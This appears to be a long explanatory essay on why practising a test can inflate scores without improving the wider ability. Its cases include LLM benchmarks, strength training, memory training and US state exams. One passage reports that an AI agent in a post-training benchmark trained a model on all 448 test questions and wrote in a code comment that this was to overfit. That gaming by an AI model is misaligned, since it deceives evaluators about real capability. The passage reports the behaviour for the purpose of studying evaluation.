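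The people who built the training tasks started from real professional problems in 25 fields, including payroll and radio astronomy, and kept looking for kinds of work that their existing tasks didn't cover. The practice was therefore fairly broad if the goal ability is working in a terminal, but its breadth is much weaker support for the claim that the model has become a better programmer or reasoner.

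### Asking for the easiest way to raise the score

An evaluator can learn something about a benchmark without knowing how anyone trained for it. shash42 recommends asking what the simplest way to raise the score would be, because people and training procedures will eventually find it. One version of the exercise is to imagine a model trained on enough similar questions to score 90 per cent, and then list what it still couldn't do.

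A researcher can sometimes test by experiment how closely the training resembled the test. shash42 and colleagues trained a simple program to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without seeing the question. They found that it could correctly answer at least half of MMMU Pro without the images, though the benchmark is supposed to require looking at them.

For PostTrainBench, shash42 reasoned that reinforcement learning on a small model would be difficult in ten hours on one processor. Some of the target tests also need a second model to mark open-ended answers, and that model is hard to fit on the same processor during training. Distillation from a stronger model, the shortcut described earlier, is much easier.

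Rank and colleagues find that early gains can come even more easily from answering in the right format. The untrained models average 7.5 per cent, often because they get the format wrong. Showing them a few worked examples, without training, raises the average to 18.1 per cent. The best agent in March 2026 reached only 23.2 per cent, although Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

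Scores have since risen further. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol raised one small model's score from 4.5 to 36.5 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for the developer's own version. This result is for one model, whereas the earlier figures are averages of four. If Rank and colleagues' estimate is roughly right, better formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but copying from stronger models still might.

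Some agents simply trained on the test questions. One running MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times in the training data, and wrote in a code comment that it did this to overfit. Rank and colleagues use a language model to look for such violations, and give the runs it flags the untrained model's score.

shash42's question produces a suspicion that still needs checking. An easy route may exist without anyone having taken it, and only records of the training can show whether someone did.

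### When developers disclose little

Developers usually keep those records private. Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's data but not the pretraining data of the Qwen models they also used. They warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the contamination only because its developers were open about the data. A developer who publishes nothing has given no evidence that its data is clean or that its training was narrow.

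If we know nothing about the training, we can't rule out that it covered almost none of the goal ability. A wider gain would then depend on transfer, and we can't tell from the score whether transfer happened.

If a developer says only that it removed test questions from the training data, exact copies are less likely, but this doesn't rule out thorough rewordings, data mixtures chosen by benchmark results, or environments built to resemble the test. For a famous public benchmark, it is sensible to assume some training on the test task unless the developer gives reasons to think otherwise. A benchmark released after the model was finished is safer if its questions are really new, though the developer may have trained the model on the same type of question because older benchmarks used it.

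If contamination seems unlikely, a high score is still evidence that the model can do tasks of the tested type under similar conditions. That may be enough for a buyer who needs exactly those tasks. Someone who wants to know about the wider ability will have to see how the model does on tasks its developer had no particular reason to train for.

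## Strength and memory experiments in which people practised the test

The obvious way to check a gain is to give a second test that the training did not target. With schools and language models, the result can be hard to interpret because outsiders know little about the training. It is easier to interpret in experiments on people, where researchers decide what each person practises and assign people to groups at random. A clear difference between the groups at the end is then probably due to the practice.

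### Getting stronger by taking the strength test

The usual test of strength is the one-repetition maximum, or maximal lift, which is the heaviest weight a person can lift once with correct technique. Mattocks and colleagues (2017), in *Practicing the Test Produces Strength Equivalent to Higher Volume Training*, randomly assigned 38 untrained people to one of two eight-week programmes. Both used the chest press and the knee extension, in which people straighten a leg against a weight. One group trained conventionally, doing four sets of each exercise and continuing each set until they couldn't lift the weight again, usually after 8 to 12 repetitions. The other group came in twice a week and only took the test, making up to five attempts per visit to lift as much as possible once.

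By the end, the conventional group had lifted about 13,000 kg more in total than the test-takers on the chest press, and about 11,000 kg more with the dominant leg. But their maximal lifts had not improved detectably more. The test-takers gained 1.1 kg more on the chest press and 1.0 kg less with the dominant leg, and both differences were within the margin of error. That margin was fairly wide, as the chest press results are compatible with anything from a 4.8 kg advantage for the test-takers to a 2.4 kg advantage for the conventional group.

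The conventional group did more work, and their muscles grew more at most of the places Mattocks and colleagues measured. Their endurance in the dominant leg also improved by two more repetitions than the other group's. Upper-body endurance improved about equally in both groups.

Mattocks and colleagues also gave two other strength tests. In an isometric test, people push or pull as hard as they can against something that doesn't move. In an isokinetic test, they do so against a lever that moves at a fixed speed. Changes on these tests did not differ between the groups either. This doesn't show that practising the test makes people as strong in general as conventional training does, because the changes could also be similar if neither group improved much, and the experiment lacked a non-exercising group for comparison.

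*Do Individual Responses to Resistance Exercise Exist to an Extent* (Dankel, 2019) describes a larger experiment that did have such a group. The 151 people who completed it either did no training, did four sets of dumbbell curls to failure, or made up to five maximal attempts at a single curl. The two exercise groups trained three times a week for six weeks, with only their dominant arm. The table gives the average changes, adjusted for where people started.

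| Group | Maximal lift, trained arm | Maximal lift, other arm | Muscle thickness, middle of trained upper arm | Isokinetic strength, trained arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise | +0.45 kg | +0.45 kg | 0.00 cm | −0.5 Nm |
| Test only | +2.34 kg | +1.54 kg | +0.06 cm | +0.4 Nm |
| Four sets | +2.41 kg | +0.85 kg | +0.23 cm | +0.4 Nm |

The test-takers' maximal lift rose by 19 per cent on average, but their isokinetic strength rose by less than 2 per cent, a change Dankel could not distinguish from that in people who did no exercise. He calculated that the isokinetic results were about five and a half times more likely if training had made no difference than if it had.

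The people who did conventional training had similar results. Their maximal lift rose by 22 per cent and their isokinetic strength by 2.5 per cent. They did almost ten times as many repetitions as the test-takers (732 on average, compared with 76), but their training was no broader, because every repetition was the same curl.

More surprisingly, the test-takers also improved by about a kilogram more than the no-exercise group with the arm they had not trained, even though their practice hardly improved the trained arm's results on a different test. We would expect this if they had mainly learned how to make a maximal attempt at a curl. *Can the cross-education of strength attenuate the impact of detraining* similarly reports that after four weeks of training one arm, the maximal lift rose significantly in both arms, but isometric and isokinetic strength did not.

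Dankel's experiment has some weaknesses. The people running the strength tests knew which group each participant was in. Test practice may also have made the test-takers' muscles grow a little, because at one of the three places measured, the difference from the no-exercise group only just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

In an earlier and much smaller study, *Muscle adaptations following 21 consecutive days of strength test familiarization* (Dankel and colleagues, 2017), five trained people tested both arms every day for three weeks. One arm did only a maximal curl and an isometric test, while the other also did three sets of curls at 70 per cent of the maximum. The maximal lift rose by 1.9 kg in the arm that was only tested and by 2.2 kg in the arm that also trained. Only the second arm's muscle grew, by 0.28 cm.

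According to the review *Resistance Exercise Minimal Dose Strategies for Increasing Muscle Strength*, isometric strength did not improve in either arm, although the participants practised that test daily too. This makes it harder to attribute the better lifts to a general increase in strength. Comparing two arms of the same person removes differences between people, but practice with one arm can improve the other, so the arm that was only tested may have benefited from the other arm's training sets. The study had only five participants, so it is best seen as support for the larger experiments.

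### Whether the improvement counts depends on the goal

The test-takers improved their lift with about a tenth of the repetitions, but with little or no muscle growth. Their gain is real for a competitive weightlifter whose event is the tested lift, but it would mislead an older person who wants to slow the loss of muscle.

These results are hardest to interpret for someone who wants to be stronger in general, for carrying furniture or getting up from a chair. Dankel's isokinetic results suggest that most of the gain in the lift would not help her. But Saeterbakken, Stien and colleagues (2025), in *Task Specificity of Dynamic Resistance Training and Its Transferability*, point out that isometric tests do not necessarily resemble daily tasks either, and that lifts may represent them better. Both kinds of test are only proxies for everyday strength. If a gain does not appear on the second test,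 the gain may be narrow, or the second test may measure something different.

Saeterbakken and colleagues combined 43 studies, with 1,660 participants, in which people trained with ordinary weights and then took both a lifting test and an isometric test. They expressed each gain as an effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores. The effect size was 0.98 for lifting and 0.42 for isometric strength, so roughly two fifths of the gain transferred. This ratio is rough because the two tests have different scales. The gains are also before-and-after changes, so they may include some improvement that would have happened without the training.

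This is more transfer than Dankel found. His study was short and used a single arm exercise, whereas most of the 43 studies tested the legs, and some lasted much longer. The evidence suggests that weight training usually makes people stronger in ways they haven't practised, though by less than their lifts improve.

Measuring strength only by the maximal lift can also make a programme look less effective than it is. In *Muscle Adaptations to High-Load Training and Very Low-Load Training*, people who did knee extensions at 70 per cent of their maximum raised their maximal lift from 29.4 to 32.6 kg, while none of the groups who trained at 15 per cent improved significantly on that lift. Yet isometric strength rose by about 5 per cent across the programmes, with no detectable difference between heavy and light training. Heavy training probably did better on the maximal lift partly because it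 is closer to practising that test. A meta-analysis, *Non-Specific Strength Changes Between High- and Low-Load Isotonic Resistance Training*, found the evidence inconclusive on whether heavy or light training is better for less familiar strength tests.

Researchers also disagree about whether muscle growth makes people stronger at all. Dankel, Buckner and colleagues, in *Correlations Do Not Show Cause and Effect*, argue that no direct evidence shows that growth from training contributes to gains in strength. *Exercise-Induced Myofibrillar Hypertrophy is a Contributory Cause of Gains in Muscle Strength* (2019) argues that it does contribute. Experiments of six or eight weeks can't settle this, because if bigger muscles eventually allow bigger lifts, people who only practise the test might not fall behind for a year or two.

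### Familiarisation and the learning effect

People get better at a strength test by taking it, which makes it harder to tell whether a training programme builds strength. NeuRA's *The learning effect with 1RM strength tests*, a summary by an Australian neuroscience institute, describes an experiment in which Lori Ploutz-Snyder tested 13 women on the knee extension until they stopped improving. The young women improved by 12 per cent over three or four sessions, and the older women by 22 per cent over eight or nine. If a trial had tested the older women once, trained them for two months and tested them again, some of this improvement would have looked like an effect of the training.

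The usual remedy is a familiarisation session, in which people practise the test before researchers record a starting score. In the S = G + T model, much of the test-specific skill then develops before measurement begins. One session is often too few. NeuRA's review of about 20 studies found that scores on some lifts kept rising through the third or fourth day of testing, even in studies that had included a familiarisation session. People with lifting experience showed the effect too.

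Adding familiarisation sessions has a drawback, because a maximal lift is exercise as well as a test. Eight or nine sessions of maximal attempts are half as many as Dankel's test-takers did in their whole programme. By the time the scores level off, some participants may have gained real strength, and the researcher will have counted that gain as familiarisation.

NeuRA therefore also recommends a control group and more than one kind of strength test. A control group that takes the same tests on the same schedule shows how much people improve from testing alone. Isometric and isokinetic tests are useful because NeuRA found no learning effect on them, probably because they require less coordination. Practice can still raise scores on them, though. *Resistance Exercise Minimal Dose Strategies* describes many experiments in which brief maximal isometric efforts, repeated on most days for weeks,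 raised isometric strength. In one, 18 consecutive days of maximal gripping strengthened the trained hand by 9.7 per cent and the other hand by 7.8 per cent.

### The 40-yard sprint

In American football, the National Football League (NFL) invites several hundred college players each year to a scouting combine, where teams watch them sprint 40 yards, jump, bench-press and run agility drills before deciding whom to hire. Many players spend the weeks before it rehearsing these drills at private training centres. For the sprint, they practise the starting stance, the first few steps and the angle of the body as they accelerate. The clock starts when the player moves, so he doesn't have to react to anything. In a match, a receiver starts upright, wears pads and has a defender in his way.

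*The NFL Combine* (Frank Kuzmits and Arthur Adams, 2008) compared combine results with measures of success, including draft position, salary and games played, for quarterbacks, running backs and wide receivers drafted between 1999 and 2004. It found no consistent relationship, except that sprint times predicted success for running backs. *On the Predictive Efficiency of Past Performance and Physical Ability* (Brian Lyons, Brian Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) found that performance in college football predicted professional performance better than the physical tests did.

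Neither study compared players who had prepared differently, so we can't tell whether the preparation caused these weak predictions. Sprinting speed may matter less than skill and judgement once a player is fast enough to be invited. Selection also weakens the correlation. A team will usually hire a slow player only if he is unusually good at something else, so among the players hired, the slow ones may do as well as the fast ones. Preparation that made everyone faster by the same amount would not weaken the correlation. To find out what the preparation does, researchers would need each player's sprint time before and after it, along with his speed in matches.

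### The student who remembered 79 digits

The digit span, psychology's counterpart to the maximal lift, is the longest list of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing it once. Most adults can repeat about seven. Intelligence tests often include the digit span as a measure of short-term memory.

In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon report that one student, Faloon himself, practised this test for more than 230 hours over about a year and a half. He had an ordinary memory when he started. An experimenter read out digits at one per second. If Faloon repeated them all correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. His span rose from 7 digits to 79.

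Faloon was a keen long-distance runner, and he began to hear groups of three or four digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups make no sense as times, so he added ages and a few dates. He remembered 893 as 89.3 years, a very old man. He then had a handful of meaningful items to remember instead of a long string of digits. As the lists grew, he arranged the groups into larger groups to recall them in the right order, and he repeated the last few digits to himself to keep them in mind.

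The experimenters tested this explanation by changing the lists. His span fell almost to where it had begun when they gave him digits that he could not turn into running times, and rose by about a fifth when they gave him lists containing only possible running times. When they switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, he could repeat only about six consonants.

The letter test suggests that the basic capacity of his short-term memory had not changed, and so does the small size of his groups, which almost always held three or four digits. A psychologist who knew only his digit span would have thought his short-term memory was extraordinary. His skill did extend beyond the exact task he had practised, since he matched famous memory experts on other tests with digits, but only as far as he could use his code. This was only one person, and he took the letter test well before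 the end of his training, but the experiments that changed the lists make the explanation unusually convincing.

### Whether memory training raises intelligence

Through practice, Faloon developed a trick for one kind of material. Later researchers hoped that a more demanding exercise, with less room for tricks, would improve a more general ability. They focused on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with better working memory tend to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. This correlation made it worth testing whether training working memory would raise fluid intelligence, but did not show that it would.

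In *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi, Martin Buschkuehl and colleagues studied 70 young adults, about half of whom trained for between 8 and 19 days on an exercise called the dual n-back. In this exercise, a person watches a square jump around a screen while listening to a series of letters, and responds whenever the position or the letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. That number goes up as the person improves. The trained group improved more than the untrained group on matrix tests, in which people choose the pattern that completes a grid, and the gains were larger for those who trained longer.

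Matrix puzzles look different from the n-back, so this appeared to be far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the practised one. (Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks.) But David Moody (2009), in *Can Intelligence Be Increased by Training on a Task of Working Memory?*, pointed out that most of the participants had only ten minutes for a matrix test that normally takes 45. They would not have had time for many of the harder questions, which demand the most reasoning. The group that trained for only eight days took a different matrix test and showed no significant benefit.

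The control group was another problem, because it had done nothing between the two tests. People who have spent weeks on a demanding exercise may expect to do better and try harder. Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo Effects in Cognitive Training*, recruited some people with a flyer that promised cognitive enhancement and others with a neutral one, then gave everyone the same hour of training. The first group improved on intelligence tests by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the second did not improve. An hour of training is very unlikely to have raised anyone's intelligence by that much, though expectation may not explain the whole difference, because the flyers may have attracted different kinds of people.

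Later experiments therefore used active control groups, whose members spend the same time on a different exercise. In *No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement After Working Memory Training* (2013), Thomas Redick and colleagues compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of searching for targets on a screen, and with no training. Both trained groups became much better at their own exercise, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of a large set of tests, including several measures of fluid intelligence. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Intelligence in Healthy Young Adults* (2012), by Weng-Tink Chooi and Lee Thompson, also reported no improvement in intelligence.

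Meta-analyses show that the benefits of training shrink as the tests become less like the training. Anna Soveri and colleagues (2017), in *Working Memory Training Revisited*, combined 33 randomised trials of n-back training. The trained groups outscored the controls by about 0.6 standard deviations on unpractised versions of the n-back, about 0.2 on other working-memory tests, and slightly less than that on tests of fluid intelligence. The last figure, if right, equals two or three IQ points.

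In a meta-analysis, Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) put the effect on fluid intelligence at 0.24 standard deviations, or between three and four IQ points. The dispute is largely about whether even an effect this small is real. Michael Dougherty and colleagues (2016), in *Reevaluating the Effectiveness of N-back Training on Transfer Through the Bayesian Lens*, reanalysed the same studies and found that the evidence for a benefit came from studies with passive control groups, while those with active control groups favoured no effect. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training of all kinds. They found reliable gains on other working-memory tests but no convincing gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with active controls.

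Au and colleagues replied that active control groups had not improved more than passive ones. If expectation were inflating the results, they argued, people doing a convincing substitute exercise should have improved too. They concluded that the studies must differ in some other way. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the benefit is so hard to find in the better-controlled experiments. A substitute exercise may also create weaker expectations than one that feels like mental training.

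Another defence is that training works for some people. Jaeggi and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Individual Differences in Cognitive Training and Transfer*, found improved reasoning relative to an active control group among volunteers who were keen to train. They suggested that differences in motivation and starting ability could explain why other experiments had failed. Anja Pahor, Aaron Seitz and Jaeggi (2022) later reported that people whose reasoning improved also tended to have improved on an unpractised version of the n-back. That fits the idea that far transfer depends on near transfer. But researchers can't randomly assign people to improve on the unpractised version, and those who improved on both tests may just have tried harder the second time.

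## Checking school exam gains against a second exam

Many American states reward or penalise schools according to their pupils' results on a state exam, a policy known as test-based accountability. When results rise, officials usually say that pupils are learning more. Unlike the people in the strength and memory experiments, these pupils were not assigned to training groups at random, and outsiders rarely know what their teachers practised with them. But researchers can check whether similar pupils improved as much, over the same years, on another exam in the same subject that nobody had prepared them for.

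The usual second exam is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government gives to samples of pupils, mainly in fourth and eighth grade. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) explain why it is suitable. Each pupil answers only some of the questions for the grade, so the whole exam can cover much more of the subject than one pupil would have time for. Trained administrators, rather than the pupils' own teachers, give the exam. Pupils and schools don't receive scores, so a teacher would gain nothing by drilling a class for it.

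### Texas reading scores on two exams

The two exams have different scales, so to compare gains, researchers measure them in standard deviations of pupils' scores. Klein and colleagues did this for Texas. Pupils there had to pass the state exam, the TAAS, to graduate, and its results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid.

Between 1994 and 1998, the average reading score of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS and by 0.13 on NAEP. If scores follow a bell curve, the TAAS gain would move a pupil from the middle of the 1994 distribution to about the 62nd percentile, and the NAEP gain would move her to about the 55th. If NAEP measured reading fairly, 0.13 ÷ 0.31, or about two fifths, of the TAAS gain was real, and the other 0.18 standard deviations were score inflation. White pupils nationally also improved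 slightly on NAEP, and those in Texas gained only 0.08 standard deviations more, so the state's policies may not explain all of the 0.13.

The difference between TAAS and NAEP gains was larger for Black and Hispanic pupils. In fourth-grade reading, they gained up to 0.49 on the TAAS, but pupils of colour gained only 0.15 on NAEP. By 1998 the gap between Black and white pupils was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP, where it had widened slightly. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have done the most test preparation. They add that the TAAS was too easy for some of the best pupils, whose scores couldn't rise much further, and this would also have narrowed the gap on the TAAS.

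Texas did make real progress in one subject, mathematics. Fourth-graders' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group, well above the national increase. Their TAAS gains were even larger.

Newspapers and officials usually report the percentage of pupils who pass, but comparing pass rates can be very misleading. According to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*, Oklahoma reported in 2024 that the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen by 24 percentage points in two years. The state had lowered its standard for proficiency and did not disclose this when it published the results.

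### A district whose pupils went back to an old exam

Researchers can also give the second exam themselves. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice exam with another after 1986. In 1990, they gave the old exam to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the middle-ranking school's results in grade equivalents. A typical American pupil in the seventh month of third grade scores 3.7.

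| Exam | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old exam, 1986, its last year of official use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New exam, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New exam, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old exam again, 1990 | 3.83 | 3.4 |

The official mathematics results fell sharply in 1987 and then recovered fully. Yet on the exam used in 1986, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind the pupils of 1986. The simplest explanation is that teachers had stopped preparing pupils for the old exam and learned to prepare them for the new one. In that case, the 1986 score was inflated too. When Koretz and colleagues adjusted the old exam to more recent national norms, the median school scored about six months lower on it than on the new exam. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower.

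The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old exam fell by four months here too, but in 1990 the middle-ranking school did about equally well on both exams. Scores on the new reading exam had hardly risen since 1987, so there was less gain that could have been inflated.

The pupils may have tried less hard on an exam that didn't count, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of six months. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave another group of pupils a parallel form of the new exam, with different questions in the same style, a few weeks after the official one. This didn't count either, yet the pupils scored within a month's schooling of their official results. Some of them may still have tried less hard and made up for it through recent practice.

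The pupils could answer the parallel form's new questions, which were of the familiar kind, so they had not simply memorised answers. But they did much worse when the exam changed. Another group took a test with the same content as the new exam but with open-ended questions. They scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading, even after Koretz and colleagues used results from two other districts to adjust for the harder format.

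*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, argues that there is little evidence of score inflation under high stakes, and objects that this study didn't identify the district or the tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences, and even with that promise, one district withdrew weeks before the testing. The criticism is partly fair, because outsiders can't check the results, which were preliminary and came from one grade in one district. The Texas comparison uses public data, so outsiders can check it.

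### Chicago's two exams

In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago began to judge pupils and schools by the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS). Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score to move up, and the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils met national norms in reading. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) compared Chicago's results with the city's earlier trend and with results in other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. He estimated that the policy raised ITBS scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

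Chicago's pupils also took a state exam, the IGAP, which did not count under the new policy. Their IGAP scores had been catching up with those of other urban districts in Illinois before 1997, and they kept rising afterward without a comparable jump. Once Jacob allowed for the earlier trend, the policy's estimated effect on IGAP scores was slightly negative.

The IGAP was an imperfect second exam, however. Jacob notes that schools had treated it as the important exam until the mid-1990s, a period when the state published its results and used them to put weak schools on a watch list. If teachers then moved their preparation from the IGAP to the ITBS, pupils would have lost some skill useful only on the IGAP, and that loss could have hidden a real improvement in mathematics or reading. The IGAP data also stop in 1998, while the effect on the ITBS kept growing until 2000. The evidence for inflation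 is still strong, but it doesn't show that Chicago's pupils learned nothing extra.

### How schools raise scores

A school can raise its mathematics scores in several ways, and only some of them inflate the scores.

| What the school does | Example | Does it inflate the mathematics score? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches more mathematics, or teaches it better | An extra lesson each week on the whole course | No |
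| Moves time from untested topics to tested ones | More fractions, less estimation | Yes, if the exam gives the tested topics more weight than they deserve |
| Coaches pupils on question formats | Ways to eliminate wrong options | Yes, beyond what pupils need to understand the instructions |
| Cheats | A teacher corrects the answer sheets | Yes, entirely |

Extra mathematics teaching can take time from other subjects, and the mathematics score doesn't measure that loss. In Chicago, gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which didn't count. If a teacher takes an hour from science and uses it to teach the whole mathematics course, her pupils' higher scores reflect a real improvement in mathematics, but they are not evidence that the pupils are better educated overall. Jacob also cites a survey in Kentucky, which tested mathematics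 and science in different grades. Teachers there moved time towards the subject tested in their grade.

Jacob could look for a shift towards tested topics because Chicago used the same version of the ITBS in 1994, 1996 and 1998. The share of pupils who answered a basic mathematics question correctly rose by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for questions on more complex skills such as estimation and problem-solving. Among the main computational skills, fraction calculations improved most, by nearly six points. Pupils did not improve at choosing strategies for word problems. Teachers had apparently concentrated on skills that the ITBS tested heavily and that were easy to teach.

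Reading scores rose about equally on all types of question, but they rose more toward the end of the exam. Pupils in 1998 did 3.6 points better on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 points better on the last fifth. Jacob attributes this to effort, since pupils who used to give up or guess near the end now kept working. As with the learner who had never seen the test format, the 1998 scores may be more accurate than the earlier ones, but the rise exaggerates how much the pupils' reading improved.

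Random guessing can explain at most 10 to 15 per cent of the ITBS gains, and cheating explains even less. In separate research, Jacob and Steven Levitt found that classroom cheating increased substantially after the policy began but accounted for an extremely small part of the rise in scores, so eliminating it would have left most of the inflation in place.

A school can also raise its average by testing fewer weak pupils. The share of Chicago pupils in special education, many of whom were exempt from the exam, rose from 11.6 to 13.9 per cent. Jacob adjusted his estimates for pupils' earlier scores, which should have removed much of this effect, but published averages usually have no such adjustment.

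### More recent evidence from all the states

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, August 2026), the most recent comparison, covers the whole country. It compares two-year changes on state exams with changes on NAEP between 2009 and 2024, for reading and mathematics in fourth and eighth grade, and leaves out periods in which a state changed its exam or its standards. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores, or fell more slowly, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years.

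Two earlier studies they cite each found a difference of 0.08 over two years, one in 26 states between 2003 and 2005 and the other in four states in the 1990s. The Texas difference of 0.18 over four years works out at 0.09 every two years, so Texas may have been less unusual than its critics thought. A difference of 0.05 every two years is small, but over ten years it would add up to 0.25, as much as the whole reading gain Jacob found in Chicago. States often replace their exams before the difference can build up for that long.

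The averages hide some large disagreements between the two exams. *A Tale of Two Tests* (Vahle and Hitt, 2025) reports that Missouri's NAEP scores fell significantly in both subjects between 2019 and 2024, while the state's own exams showed very different results, especially in mathematics.

reardon and colleagues also show why a single comparison can mislead. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different average. They estimate the reliability of two-year NAEP changes at 0.45, which means that more than half of the variation between states in these changes is noise. If one state's exam scores rise by 0.10 while its NAEP scores stay flat, it could easily be bad luck in the sample. The same difference in 30 states would be much harder to dismiss.

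After correcting for noise, Reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between changes in state exam scores and changes in NAEP scores. States that improve more on their own exams tend to improve more on NAEP, and the researchers find that the best estimate of progress combines both exams. But here too, a high correlation does not show that the gains on state exams are the right size.

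### When the second exam is wrong

NAEP follows a national framework, while each state writes its exam to match its own curriculum. Pupils in a state that spends a lot of time on statistics might make real progress that NAEP barely measures. Similarly, a second test of ten types that the drilled learner had not practised would show none of her four-point gain in goal ability.

Klein and colleagues quote the measurement expert Robert Linn, who accepted that a disagreement between exams does not prove NAEP right. They ask in reply how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. That is a reasonable answer when people want to know whether children can read, but it is weaker for a specialised subject, where experts may disagree about what pupils should learn.

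If pupils always try a bit less hard on NAEP, their scores will be too low every year, but the change from year to year will be about right. Comparing gains on two exams becomes misleading when effort changes on one but not the other, as it probably did on the ITBS reading exam in Chicago.

The pupils who take NAEP can also change. The average NAEP reading score of Kentucky fourth-graders rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but Lauress Wise reports that the share of pupils excluded from the exam rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent over those years. If most of the excluded pupils were poor readers, some of the gain could have come from leaving them out. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, describes how a researcher checked this by finding pupils with similar results on the state's own exam, which schools had prepared for. He concluded that the NAEP gain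 was as large as originally reported.

### Accountability gains that appeared on NAEP

Accountability may still improve learning. The best evidence that it can comes from the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which required every state to test pupils and judge schools by the results. The law changed less in states that already had such policies. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2009) compared how NAEP scores changed in those states and in states where accountability was new. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved, particularly among low-achieving groups, but they found no evidence that reading improved.

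Coaching for state exams is unlikely to explain a mathematics gain of that size on an exam that schools had little reason to prepare for. Jacob had earlier found substantial test-specific improvement in Chicago, but the two results are compatible. Pressure on schools can lead teachers both to teach more mathematics and to coach pupils for the state exam. Pupils then do get better at mathematics, but by less than their state exam scores suggest.

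In 2000, two reports from the research organisation RAND caused a public argument about test scores in Texas. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how one report praised the state's gains on NAEP, a national exam, while the other, by Klein and colleagues, questioned its gains on the TAAS, the state's own exam. The report by Klein and colleagues came out two weeks before the presidential election. The first report mainly compared Texas with other states, and the second mainly examined whether the TAAS exaggerated the state's progress. Texas could have had both better schools than most states and inflated TAAS scores, and the argument arose partly because readers overlooked this possibility. The reports did disagree, however, about how impressive the state's NAEP gains were.

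Scores may have fallen in recent years partly because federal accountability pressure on schools eased. Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research (2026) discusses this explanation, but the economist Tom Kane, who studies these trends, calls the evidence circumstantial. Accountability seemed to help most in mathematics, but the most persistent recent declines have been in reading.

### Exams worth teaching to

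The education researcher W. James Popham argued in *The Merits of Measurement-Driven Instruction* (1987) that teachers will teach to an exam with serious consequences, so its designers should use that influence to get important things taught. He wanted designers to test a manageable number of worthwhile skills and to describe those skills clearly enough for teachers to plan lessons around them. In later work he condemned drilling pupils on copies of the questions, which he distinguished from teaching the knowledge and skills that the questions represent.

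This argument is serious because a pupil who prepares for an exam by writing essays gets better at writing essays. As an exam covers more of the goal ability, preparing for it becomes broader training, and the complaint about teaching to the test weakens. Bad exams also do damage that better ones might avoid. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology), Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, writes that teachers didn't spend time on higher-order thinking when schools tested only simple skills. Popham could accept her evidence and conclude that schools should test higher-order thinking.

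Koretz replies that no exam can cover enough of the goal. Pupils have a few hours for a subject they have studied for years, so any exam is a small sample, and teachers can partly predict that sample from previous exams. The Texas exam had new questions every year, but they closely resembled the old ones, which the state published. Popham's clear descriptions could make this worse, because a description precise enough to guide lessons also helps teachers see what they can leave out.

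Kentucky tried something close to Popham's idea in the 1990s. According to a chapter from the Hoover Institution, the proposals behind its school reform included higher standards, alternatives to conventional tests and cash incentives. The resulting exam, KIRIS, relied heavily on written answers. Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), and the teachers reported broad changes in their teaching as well as focused test preparation. They attributed the first gains in their own schools much more to preparation and familiarity with the exam than to better knowledge or skills.

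We can't judge the size of the inflation from teachers' opinions. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* examined how far the large KIRIS gains reflected real learning, and Klein and colleagues cite it as evidence of score inflation. Kentucky's experience suggests that asking for written answers is not enough to prevent score inflation, since teachers can learn what a particular set of markers rewards.

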